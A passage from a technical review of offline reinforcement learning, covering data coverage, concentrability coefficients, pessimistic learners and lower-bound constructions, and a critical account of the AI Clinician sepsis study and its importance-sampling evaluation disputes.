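|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dispatching rules | 0.58 | 1.0 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.89 | 3.0 | 13.1% |
| Both | 0.81 | 4.0 | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 0.58 | 7.7 | 10.7% |

Across these and some additional datasets, SACo had a rank correlation of −0.946 with excess time, while TQ had no significant correlation. The SACo figures use the dispatching-rule data as the reference, which had only 16 schedules per problem, compared with 100 in the random data. Dataset size therefore explains part of the difference in coverage. But the genetic algorithm supplied 200 schedules per problem and covered less than half as many pairs as the random choices. The gains in schedule length are less certain, because results from the first two sources varied by about two percentage points between training runs.

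Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the success of random data to two features of scheduling. Every schedule has the same number of decisions, so a random policy always reaches the end. The reward after each decision also measures how much that decision lengthened the schedule.

They tested the first feature by giving each recorded schedule a 10 per cent chance of stopping at every step, so only about 0.5 per cent of schedules with 50 decisions would reach the end. Excess time rose from 11.6 to 39.1 per cent with random data, and from 11.9 to 27.4 per cent with dispatching rules. Making the reward less informative also removed the advantage of random data. Episodes in robot and Atari tasks can also end early, when the robot falls or the game is lost, so the scheduling result may not carry over to those tasks.

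The benefit also depended on the learner. IQL, which never uses unseen actions in its targets, did worst with random data.

### Coverage for agents that adapt in context

*In-context reinforcement learning* trains one network on records from many tasks. On a new task, the network adapts by reading its own recent actions and rewards, without changing its weights. The training data must cover enough different tasks as well as enough actions. For example, in a game where an agent looks for a hidden goal, a dataset might contain every move from every cell but only a few goal locations.

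Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, varied the number of goals and the number of training histories per goal. Their baseline, Algorithm Distillation, learns to predict the next action in another agent's learning history. Replacing that objective with CQL improved the average score on new goals by 28.8 per cent, and plain DQN improved it by 16.6 per cent. In the harder of their two grid games, Algorithm Distillation did noticeably worse with one history per goal than with five, while the other methods did only slightly worse once the data covered enough goals.

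The best method depended on the stage of training that the data came from. DQN did best when trained on only the early, low-quality part of each history, but did much worse than CQL and IQL on late, nearly expert data. On simulated robots, Tarasov and colleagues found that ordinary TD3 did worse than Algorithm Distillation, while TD3+BC and IQL did better. These robot data also came from complete training histories, so ExORL's result for TD3 doesn't extend to every varied dataset.

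*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation with Q-learning targets on random and expert data. In a task of choosing among ten options, the Q-learning version stayed stable as the share of expert data fell, while imitation was highly sensitive to that share. The paper also reports that in Darkroom, a hidden-goal game, random data sometimes trained a better agent than expert data because they covered more states and actions. The evidence for this advantage is mixed, since expert data did better in a separate test in the paper, scoring 18.29 against 14.46 for random data.

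The theoretical guarantee still requires the data to include the actions of an optimal policy. In a test with deliberately missing actions, the method continued to overestimate the values of some of them, and adding a CQL penalty did not reliably help.

### When exploration is unsafe

These exploration experiments all used simulators or games, where a fall or collision wastes only computing time. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) warns that running a highly exploratory algorithm in a real setting may be costly, slow or dangerous, and that real datasets are likely to be smaller and less varied. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driving company that cannot put an unsafe controller on the road to get better data.

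Limited randomisation may still be acceptable. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) considers policies whose expected reward must be at least a fraction α of the current policy's, whatever reward between 0 and 1 each action gives. A policy meets this condition if it gives every action at least α times its probability under the current policy.

Suppose the delivery driver takes four roads with probabilities of 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, and α is 0.9. She must keep at least 63, 18 and 9 per cent for the first three, which leaves up to 10 per cent for the fourth, the hill road. A thousand trips could then include about 100 on a road that does not appear in her old logbook. Choosing all four roads equally often would meet the condition only if α were about 0.36 or lower.

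This guarantee is much weaker when an action could be disastrous. If rewards range from −100 to 10, they must first be shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the 90 per cent is measured from the worst outcome. A current average of 2 is 102 above that outcome, and 90 per cent of 102 is 91.8, so the rule would allow the average to fall to −8.2. The guarantee also covers only the average, so it does not protect an individual patient from a harmful treatment.

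In such settings, people can first rule out unacceptable actions and randomise only among the rest. If doctors consider two doses equally reasonable, tossing a coin gives a fair comparison and removes confounding from that choice, because no unrecorded symptom can influence the coin. On a tenth of her shifts, the driver could toss a coin to choose between the coast road and the ring road, whether or not her colleague phones. Those shifts would show how the coast road performs on ordinary days.

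But a small experiment gives an imprecise estimate. Two hundred shifts would include about ten coin-toss trips on each road. With the earlier standard deviation of £6, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about £2.70.

Other methods choose the probabilities to make each trial more informative. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) designs a behaviour policy for evaluating a target policy. The resulting estimates vary no more than those from running the target policy, and the expected safety cost stays within a chosen margin of the target policy's cost. *SaVeR* (2024) instead keeps the expected return during data collection close to that of a baseline policy.

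Randomising single decisions rarely produces a long sequence of unusual ones. If each decision has a 10 per cent chance of being unusual, five unusual decisions in a row will occur on average once in 100,000 attempts. Randomising among acceptable actions also provides no evidence about the actions that people ruled out.

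## Constructed problems that show how much coverage is needed

Experiments on robots and games show that wider coverage often helps, but they can't show how much coverage a learner needs in general. Theorists study this by constructing decision problems that look alike in the data but require different actions. If no dataset of a given size can reliably tell the problems apart, every possible algorithm does badly on at least one of them.

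The two-world example is an extreme case, because both worlds produce exactly the same data. In most constructions the data differ slightly. Suppose there are two possible problems, and choosing wrongly costs g in either. Whatever the learner does, its average loss in one of them is at least

g · (1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both problems generate every dataset with the same probability and 1 if no dataset could come from both. More records usually raise TV. If an action pays off with probability 0.50 in one problem and 0.51 in the other, a learner needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 records of that action to tell which problem it faces.

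### The concentrability coefficient

The usual measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient*. For a policy π it is

C^π = max d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d^π(s, a) is the share of time that π spends on a state-action pair, with later steps discounted, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the data. The maximum runs over all pairs, and 0/0 counts as 0. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the coefficient is never below 1. It equals 1 if the data have the same distribution as π's own visits, and it is infinite if π visits a pair that the data can never contain.

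In a one-step problem, a policy that always takes the best action has d = 1 for that action. If 2 per cent of the records contain that action, the coefficient is 1/0.02 = 50, and a dataset of 5,000 records has about 100 examples of it.

*All-policy* coverage requires one bound on C^π that holds for every policy, while *single-policy* coverage requires a bound for only one good policy. If the one-step problem also has a useless action that makes up 0.01 per cent of the records, the all-policy coefficient is 10,000, but the best action's coefficient is still 50. In some problems, no dataset can provide good all-policy coverage. If ten binary choices lead to 1,024 separate endpoints, at least one endpoint has a share of the data no larger than 1/1,024, and a policy that always goes there has a coefficient of at least 1,024. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline learning theory, calls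 all-policy coverage difficult to satisfy because the coefficient can grow with the number of states.

### Ten binary choices

Suppose a driver tosses a coin to choose left or right at each of ten junctions, and the target policy always turns left. The driver's chance of taking the target's whole path is 1/2¹⁰, so the ratio for whole paths is 1,024. A hundred shifts have a 9 per cent chance of including that path at least once.

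The ratio for state-action pairs depends on the map. If both exits from each junction lead to the same next junction, the driver passes every junction on every shift and turns left at each one half the time. The coefficient is then 2, and a hundred shifts contain about 50 left turns at every junction. A learner can combine these turns into a path the driver never took.

If the roads never meet again, the driver seldom reaches the last junction on the all-left route, and the coefficient is also 1,024. Roads that meet elsewhere do not lower it. On a street grid where the driver's position depends only on how many left turns she has made, many paths merge in the middle, but the all-left route runs along the edge, so its coefficient at the last turn is still 1,024. The coefficient for a policy that alternates left and right is about 8.

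### Pessimism needs coverage of only one good policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analysed what a learner can achieve when the data cover only one good policy. They began with one-step problems, where the obvious method is to choose the action with the highest average reward in the data. This method can fail even if the best action makes up nearly all of the data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain only one record of the worse action, which exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time. A million more records of the better action wouldn't change this.

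A pessimistic learner ranks each action by a *lower confidence bound*, which is its average recorded reward r̄ minus a penalty b:

b = √(2 log(4A/δ) / n)

Here A is the number of actions, n is the number of records of this action, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 3.2 for one record and 0.03 for 10,000. The learner now picks the worse action only if that action's single record is above about 4.15, which happens roughly once in 60,000 datasets.

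The proof takes three steps. Let a be any action the learner might hope to match, and let â be the one it picks.

1. With high probability, every action's true reward lies within b of its recorded average. The true reward of a is therefore at most r̄(a) + b(a), which equals its lower bound plus 2b(a).
2. The learner picked â because it has the highest lower bound, so the lower bound of a is no higher than that of â.
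3. The lower bound of â is no higher than its true reward. The true reward of a therefore exceeds that of â by at most 2b(a).

Only the penalty of a appears in the result. Badly recorded alternatives do no harm, because the learner picks one of them only if even its lower bound is high. With N records in total, a has about N/C of them, where C is its coefficient, and the loss is at most

4 √(C log(4A/δ) / N)

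with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that N is at least 8C log(2/δ). For ten actions, C = 50 and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 with about 535,000 records. The constants are generous, so fewer would often do. Halving the permitted loss requires four times as many records, and halving the good action's share of the data requires twice as many.

The argument works for any action, so the learner gets the best guarantee that any of them provides. Suppose the dataset is large enough to make the error bound 0.02√C. An action worth 0.9 that makes up 0.02 per cent of the data has an error bound of 1.4, so it guarantees nothing. An action worth 0.8 with a 2 per cent share guarantees at least 0.66, and one worth 0.6 with a 90 per cent share guarantees 0.58. The learner is therefore sure of 0.66, and doesn't need to know any of the coefficients.

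Imitation is better if the data come mostly from an expert. If the best action makes up two-thirds of 100 records, picking the most common action fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time, and the failure rate falls exponentially with more data. This approach stops working once the best action's share drops below a half. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, in one-step problems with a single state, no single setting of the penalty gives the best possible rate both above and below one half.

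### The sample size for finite problems

For longer problems, the pessimistic learner estimates transition probabilities from the data and subtracts a penalty each time it updates a value. A pair with no records gets a value of 0, the lowest possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of records that brings its policy within ε of the best one as

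N ≈ S · C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and C is the coefficient of an optimal policy. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards, a discount factor of at least 0.5, and records drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

With 100 states, C = 50, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), the formula gives 5 million records. If γ rises to 0.99 and ε stays at a tenth of the maximum, the formula gives 50 million.

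The formula doesn't depend on the number of actions. A learner that could sample every pair in a simulator would need about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where A is the number of actions. If a problem has 1,000 actions and C is 50, finding a good policy takes fewer samples with the offline data, because they concentrate on actions worth taking.

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof uses a large family of problems in which nearly every state has two actions and a hidden bit determines which is better. A policy within ε of the best must get most of the bits right, so the learner has to identify about S bits. Each record provides information of order (1 − γ)³ε²/C at most, so the learner needs at least on the order of SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) records.

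In the two-world example, "go, then slow" has a coefficient of 2 when each step is counted separately. The coefficient for "go, then fast" is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

### When values are linear in known features

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless when states are camera images. Supervised learning avoids this problem because the amount of data it needs depends on the complexity of the functions it fits, not on the number of possible inputs. One might hope that offline learning can avoid it too under *realizability*, the assumption that the learner's function class contains the true value function.

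Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, tested this hope under favorable conditions. Every state-action pair has d known features, every policy's true Q-value is a weighted sum of those features, and the data are spread as evenly as possible over all d feature directions. Ordinary regression on a one-step problem then needs a number of records roughly proportional to d. But they prove that estimating the value of even one given policy in a problem with H steps can take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records.

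When d = 8, each step of the construction has four ordinary states and one special state. The records cover both actions in the ordinary states but never include the special state.

- In every state, the first action leads to the special state of the next step.
- The features of the special state are the sum of the four ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by 2. Linearity then forces its value to be twice that of taking the first action in an ordinary state.
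- Taking the first action in an ordinary state is worth the same as being in the next special state, so the value doubles again at every step back towards the start.
- At the last step, ordinary states pay +1 or −1. The average payment is either 0 or 1/2ᴴ.

An agent that starts in the first special state earns 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Every recorded reward before the last step is 0 in both cases, so the learner has to tell them apart from the last-step rewards, which is like distinguishing a fair coin from one with a tiny bias. With H = 10, the average last-step reward is at most about 0.001, and detecting it takes on the order of 4¹⁰ records, or about a million. With H = 20, it takes about a trillion.

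When a regression works backwards from the last step, its estimate is correct on average, but each step doubles the error from the step after it. The bound applies to every way of using the data, not just bootstrapping. The result also limits policy learning. If the first choice is between a guaranteed 0.5 and entering this problem, a learner can't choose well without estimating the value of entering.

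The data in this construction cover all the features but not all the states. The evaluated policy starts in a state with no records, so its concentrability coefficient is infinite. The result therefore left open whether realizability would be enough if the data covered every state that any policy could reach.

### Good coverage and a class of two functions

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that a bounded all-policy coefficient would not be enough, even if the learner's candidates included the true value function. Dylan Foster (not Dean Foster, Wang's co-author), Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In their construction, the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and the learner knows that the true value function is one of two candidates, but it still needs a number of records that grows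 with the cube root of the number of states.

Only the first decision matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward, and action 2 leads to a random "planted" state from a hidden subset of a very large set of middle states. A planted state leads either to X, which gives a reward of 1, or to Y, which gives no reward. No policy can reach the other middle states, which lead to Z or Y. The problem belongs to one of two families, shown here with values per step before discounting.

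| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that another middle state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Payment at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Action 1 is better in the first family and action 2 in the second. The data sample all middle states equally, whether planted or not. In both families, one-eighth of the records from these states lead to X, three-eighths to Z and half to Y. A learner could identify the family from the payment at Z, but the data contain no records of that payment. This omission doesn't violate all-policy coverage because no policy can reach Z.

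The learner could find the answer by observing the same middle state several times, since only planted states ever lead to X. But if there are a million middle states, 100 records of them have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including any state twice. Without repeats, the datasets from the two families look almost the same. An online learner would only need to take action 2 a few dozen times and average the payments, however many states there were.

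The extra records cause the difficulty here, because if the data contained only planted states, the share leading to X would reveal the answer immediately. Foster and colleagues call this "over-coverage". To address the objection that no real policy could have collected records of unreachable states, they also built a layered version in which a mixture of policies collects all the data. The number of records must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective length of the task.

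The construction depends on random transitions. Foster and colleagues point out that if every action has a fixed result, all-policy coverage and realizability are enough. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain the failures on Hopper, where the simulator is deterministic and the data didn't cover the actions the learner chose.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

The best-known extra assumption is *Bellman completeness*. It requires that the exact average Q-learning target computed from any function in the learner's class is also in the class. Regression on the targets then has no systematic error at any step. With completeness and all-policy coverage, the number of records the learner needs depends on the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, not on the number of states.

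The class of two functions fails this test. Computing family 2's targets from family 1's value function gives 1/2 at planted states and 1/6 at the others. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for each possible planted subset. With 100 middle states, 25 of them planted, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ subsets. Adding a single function to a complete class can also make it incomplete. A larger network is therefore not necessarily closer to complete, even though it is more likely to contain the true value function.

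Other assumptions require stronger coverage. One version requires the data to cover every state that any transition could lead to, including transitions from unreachable states. In Foster and colleagues' construction, the data would then have to include Z and its reward. For linear values, Wang and colleagues show that evaluation works if the policy's next-step features differ little from those in the data. Their error bound includes the product of one mismatch factor per step, so over ten steps a factor of 1.1 grows to only 2.6, but a factor of 4 grows to about a million.

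Keeping whole trajectories can also help, because they record which states a policy reached. According to *A Tutorial*, later work proved that such data are enough to learn linear value functions if the class contains every policy's value function and the data cover all policies. If these conditions hold for only one policy, even data collected by running a policy are not enough.

### Coverage measured through Bellman error

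The concentrability coefficient treats every pair as unrelated to every other, so one missing pair can make it infinite. A learner with a good function class may be able to infer that pair's value from others. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that allows for this. The *Bellman error* of a function f at a pair is the difference between f(s, a) and the target computed from f itself. Their coefficient for a policy π is

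max over f of (average squared Bellman error of f where π goes) / (average squared Bellman error of f in the data)

When this coefficient is low, any function in the class that fits the data well must also fit well on the states and actions that π visits. The coefficient is never larger than the ordinary one and can be much smaller.

Suppose a one-step problem has a torque a between −1 and 1, and the class contains only functions of the form f(a) = θa. All the records use a torque of 0.5, and the target policy uses 1. The ordinary coefficient is infinite. But an error of e in θ causes a squared error of 0.25e² at 0.5 and e² at 1, so the new coefficient is 4. If the value at 1 could instead vary independently of the value at 0.5, the new coefficient would also be infinite.

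The small coefficient is useful only if the true rewards have the assumed form. In the earlier Hopper example, the critic extended a gentle upward slope to a torque at which the robot fell over. A class of straight lines would have made that extrapolation look well covered, even though no line in the class would have matched the true values.

Xie and colleagues use the coefficient to analyse a pessimistic learner. For each candidate policy, the learner keeps every function in its class whose Bellman error on the data is small, and takes the lowest value that any of these functions predicts at the start state. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The proof has the same structure as the one for lower confidence bounds. Subtracting a penalty at every step can make a good long route look bad, and applying pessimism only at the start state avoids this.

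If the class is realizable and complete for every candidate policy, the learner's loss compared with any covered policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the new coefficient and n is the number of records. If a single policy collected all the data and is among the candidates, the learner does nearly as well as that policy or better, because that policy's coefficient is 1.

Searching through every policy in this way is impractical. Xie and colleagues also give a version that is computationally efficient if a loss can be minimised efficiently over the function class, but its general error bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of records. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as much data instead of four times as much. Later theory has adopted the coefficient, and *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for data in which people compare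 pairs of trajectories.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Xie and colleagues' guarantee requires the class to suit every candidate policy, whereas methods such as CQL estimate only the optimal value function. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that realizability and completeness for that function alone are not enough when the data cover one optimal policy.

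In one construction, two first actions yield almost the same average reward, with a difference of Δ. The slightly better one leads through a large group of middle states to a state B, where a recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads through a second group to a state A, where one of two unrecorded actions gives a reward of 1. The data do not show which, so a learner that reaches A has to guess.

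The records are separate transitions. Some show a first action leading to a middle state, and others show a middle state leading to A or B. The learner must either find the same middle state in both kinds of record, which takes about √S records for S states, or detect the difference Δ in first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records. With 100 million states and Δ = 0.01, either approach needs on the order of 10,000 records. Only four value functions are possible, and all of them assign the same value to every middle state. A longer version of the problem is also hard for a learner that has whole trajectories.

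Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner must meet two separate requirements. It must estimate values accurately, and some policy must still be safe to choose despite the remaining uncertainty. Their construction makes the second requirement hard to meet. Either a clear gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for departing from a reference policy can solve this problem. Under such conditions, they also give the first sample-size analysis of CQL with function approximation.

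| What the learner knows about its function class | What the data cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a finite table | One good policy | Yes |
| Every policy's values are linear in known features | All features | No |
| It contains every policy's value function | All policies | No |
| It contains the optimal value function and is complete | All policies | Yes |
| It is realizable and complete for every candidate policy | One good policy | Yes |
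| It contains the optimal value function and is complete | One good policy | No |

Other recent work weakens the coverage requirement for particular problems. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that single-policy coverage is enough for a class of one-step problems with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Earlier analyses had assumed all-policy coverage. In their work on long simulated rollouts, Ni and colleagues define a coefficient that averages over the models plausible given the data. It is never larger than the corresponding worst-case coefficient and is sometimes smaller.

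The best rate for finite tables is now known, but only methods that estimate the transition probabilities achieve it at every level of accuracy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open question whether a method like Q-learning can match them while using less memory. In tasks with a fixed number of steps H, a simple pessimistic version of Q-learning may need H² times as many records as those methods, or 100 times as many for ten steps.

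### What a user can measure

A user can't compute the coefficient in the main theorem because it depends on the optimal policy, a point *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* makes about the standard definition. For a chosen target policy in a one-step problem, the user can estimate the coefficient by counting. An action with 100 records out of 5,000 has a coefficient of about 50. But if an action is absent from 300 records, its true share could be anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent, so its coefficient could be anything from 100 to infinity.

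In longer problems, the user must also estimate how often the target policy would visit each state. The data support that estimate only along routes they cover. The Bellman-error coefficient is no easier to compute, because it depends on the true targets at state-action pairs that may not appear in the data.

With linear features, a user can check whether the data vary in every feature direction. Xie and colleagues contrast this "easily checkable" condition with "unverifiable" assumptions about concentrability. The data in Wang and colleagues' construction would pass this check perfectly, but passing guarantees good learning only if the function class is also realizable and complete, which the data alone can't confirm.

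Pessimistic methods don't need the coefficient as an input, and in finite problems a user can compute the lower confidence bounds they produce. Suppose a one-step learner with two actions picks one that has 10,000 records and an average reward of 0.60. At the earlier setting of δ = 0.05, that action's lower confidence bound is about 0.57, so its true average reward is very probably at least that high.

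## The AI Clinician and the evaluation of treatments doctors rarely gave

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Vasopressors raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels. Doctors already use both treatments, but guidelines give little help in choosing doses for an individual patient. Researchers can test a policy for a robot or a video game by running it, but with hospital patients they have to estimate its value from the treatments doctors already gave.

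### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues selected 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis, and used 80 per cent for learning and the rest for comparing candidate policies. They then tested the chosen policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units.

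1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, each with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 states. Two further states stood for discharge and death.
3. They split the doses of each treatment into five levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors gave. Five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels make 25 possible actions.
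4. They counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. To keep the policy close to known practice, they allowed only actions that doctors had taken fairly often, and dropped transitions that appeared fewer than five times.
5. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of 100, and one who died earned −100, with γ = 0.99. *Policy iteration* then found the best policy for this model. It alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to the highest-valued action in each state, until nothing changes.

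The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In the test hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30 per cent.

### The other 237 states

The fourth step resembles BCQ's restriction to recorded actions, but an allowed action can still be rare. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics, reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, the share was 5 per cent or less.

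The training set had about 260 blocks per state on average, so 5 per cent is about 13 blocks. If a fifth of patients die, the standard error of an estimated death rate is 11 percentage points with 13 independent records and 18 with five. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several blocks can come from the same patient.

The figure of 513 also counts every state equally, so it doesn't show how much time patients spent in the other 237 states or how ill they were while in them. It covers only single decisions, whereas a patient's survival depends on a series of them.

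### Reweighting the doctors' records

*Importance sampling* estimates a target policy's value by giving more weight to records that the policy would have been likely to produce. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

probability of the action under the target policy / probability of the action under the behaviour policy

The basic estimate multiplies each patient's return by this weight and averages the results over all N patients:

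(1/N) Σ wR

Suppose doctors give a drug to 20 per cent of patients and the target policy gives it to everyone. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient has a weight of 0. In a sample of 100 patients, 28 happen to receive the drug and 21 of them survive. The estimated survival rate is 5 × 21/100, or 105 per cent.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

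Σ wR / Σ w

This gives 105/140, or 75 per cent, which is the survival rate among the treated patients. The weighted estimate can't fall outside the range of recorded outcomes, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient has any weight, the estimate equals that patient's outcome. Both versions approach the true value as the data grow, if doctors sometimes take every action the target policy would take and the states include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

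Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version to choose among 500 candidate policies, each built from a different clustering. Picking the highest of 500 estimates favours overestimates, which is one reason the test on data from other hospitals mattered. The chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 in that test, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

By a rough calculation, a survivor's reward is worth 100 × 0.99¹³ ≈ 88 at the start of 14 four-hour blocks, about the average length in the Boston data. A value of 84.5 would then mean that about 2 per cent of patients died, whereas 16.4 per cent of patients in the test records died in hospital. Adjusting two treatments would be very unlikely to reduce deaths by that much.

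### How few records count

The *effective sample size* measures how much information the weighted records carry:

(Σw)² / Σw²

A thousand records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 1,000. A set of ten records, one with a weight of 91 and nine with weights of 1, has an effective sample size of 100²/8,290, or about 1.2.

The effective sample size shrinks quickly as treatment sequences get longer. Suppose the target policy is deterministic and doctors agree with it 70 per cent of the time at each of ten independent decisions. A record gets a nonzero weight only if the doctors agreed every time, which has probability 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028. About 28 of 1,000 records match, and since their weights are equal, the effective sample size is also about 28. With twenty decisions the probability is 0.0008, so fewer than one record in 1,000 matches.

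Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy so that it took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions the rest of the time, which gives every record some weight. But if the remaining 1 per cent is shared equally, a single disagreement divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal, so records that match the recommendations still dominate. The lower quartile of the policy's estimated value in the test hospitals, 84.3, equals the discounted return for a single survivor with a full 18-block record (100 × 0.99¹⁷). This is consistent with a few survivors having most of the weight, but doesn't prove it.

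Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, measured the problem on sepsis patients from the same Boston database in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They also used 750 states and 25 actions, with a deterministic policy. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero, so the formula would give 25 at most, and less if the weights were unequal. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short sequence is easier to match. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients throughout.

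### The dispute over giving no drugs

The 2018 paper also estimated the value of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone. In most of the 500 models, this policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment decisions. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that this result was so implausible that it pointed to a fault in the model or the evaluation.

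They blamed importance sampling. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score. It hardly affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because importance sampling gives that patient almost no weight. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases. Jeter and colleagues added that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, which favours a policy of doing nothing.

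They also built their own version, using one-hour blocks and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during a long period of blood pressure below the usual target. They thought four-hour blocks were too coarse, because a patient's pressure could collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one block. The average would then look normal, and the program might learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Rewarding only survival also meant that the program received no direct reward for correcting low pressure.

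Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug estimate can't be compared with the estimates for the doctors or the AI Clinician, because the calculation discards anyone who received a drug and so uses only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias didn't explain their result, because a policy that benefited from the bias would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

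They rejected the attempted reproduction because it used a different model and a small part of the original data. It also left out patients who had not received both treatments, although whether to start a drug is among the hardest decisions doctors make. They called the patient example "cherry-picked" and defended the reward by citing evidence that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure can worsen long-term survival. They wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

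The reproduction is weak evidence of what the original policy would recommend. Jeter and colleagues also describe importance sampling as part of training, but Komorowski and colleagues learned each policy by policy iteration and used importance sampling to choose and evaluate policies. Still, the reply doesn't answer the main objection. The AI Clinician differs from the zero-drug policy in recommending more vasopressor, but that doesn't show that the patients who determined its score were typical while those who matched Gottesman and colleagues' policy were not.

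As a second kind of evidence, the 2018 paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a similar learned policy, but also for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and every dose level except the highest is small. The difference between the actual and recommended doses therefore mostly reflects how large a dose the patient received, and so how ill the patient was.

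### How no treatment can appear to save lives

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 300 are severely ill. A drug does not change the death rate in mild cases, which is 5 per cent, but lowers the death rate in severe cases from 60 to 40 per cent. If nobody received the drug, 35 mildly ill and 180 severely ill patients would die, or 21.5 per cent of the total.

Doctors give the drug to 10 per cent of the mild cases and 90 per cent of the severe ones. The untreated patients are then 630 mild cases and 30 severe ones, and 7.5 per cent of them die, compared with 33 per cent of treated patients. If the records don't include severity, which is the confounding factor, importance sampling gives every untreated patient the same weight and estimates the death rate without the drug at 7.5 per cent. That looks far better than the 16 per cent under the doctors' care.

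Recording severity corrects the estimate to 21.5 per cent. An untreated mild patient now has a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and an untreated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10.

If doctors make ten such decisions for each patient, the problem returns even with severity recorded. About 244 mild patients go untreated throughout, but a severe patient has only a one in ten billion chance of going untreated. Any realistic dataset contains no such severe patient, so the estimated death rate without the drug is 5 per cent. In one test by Gottesman and colleagues, never treating anyone appeared to outperform every other policy. They give the same explanation, that the untreated patients were a lower-risk group.

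Missing data can also distort learning. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. These patients usually received aggressive treatment and often died, and the records had no comparable patients who went untreated. The algorithm therefore ranked minimal treatment, which had no recorded outcomes for such patients, above aggressive treatment, which had poor ones.

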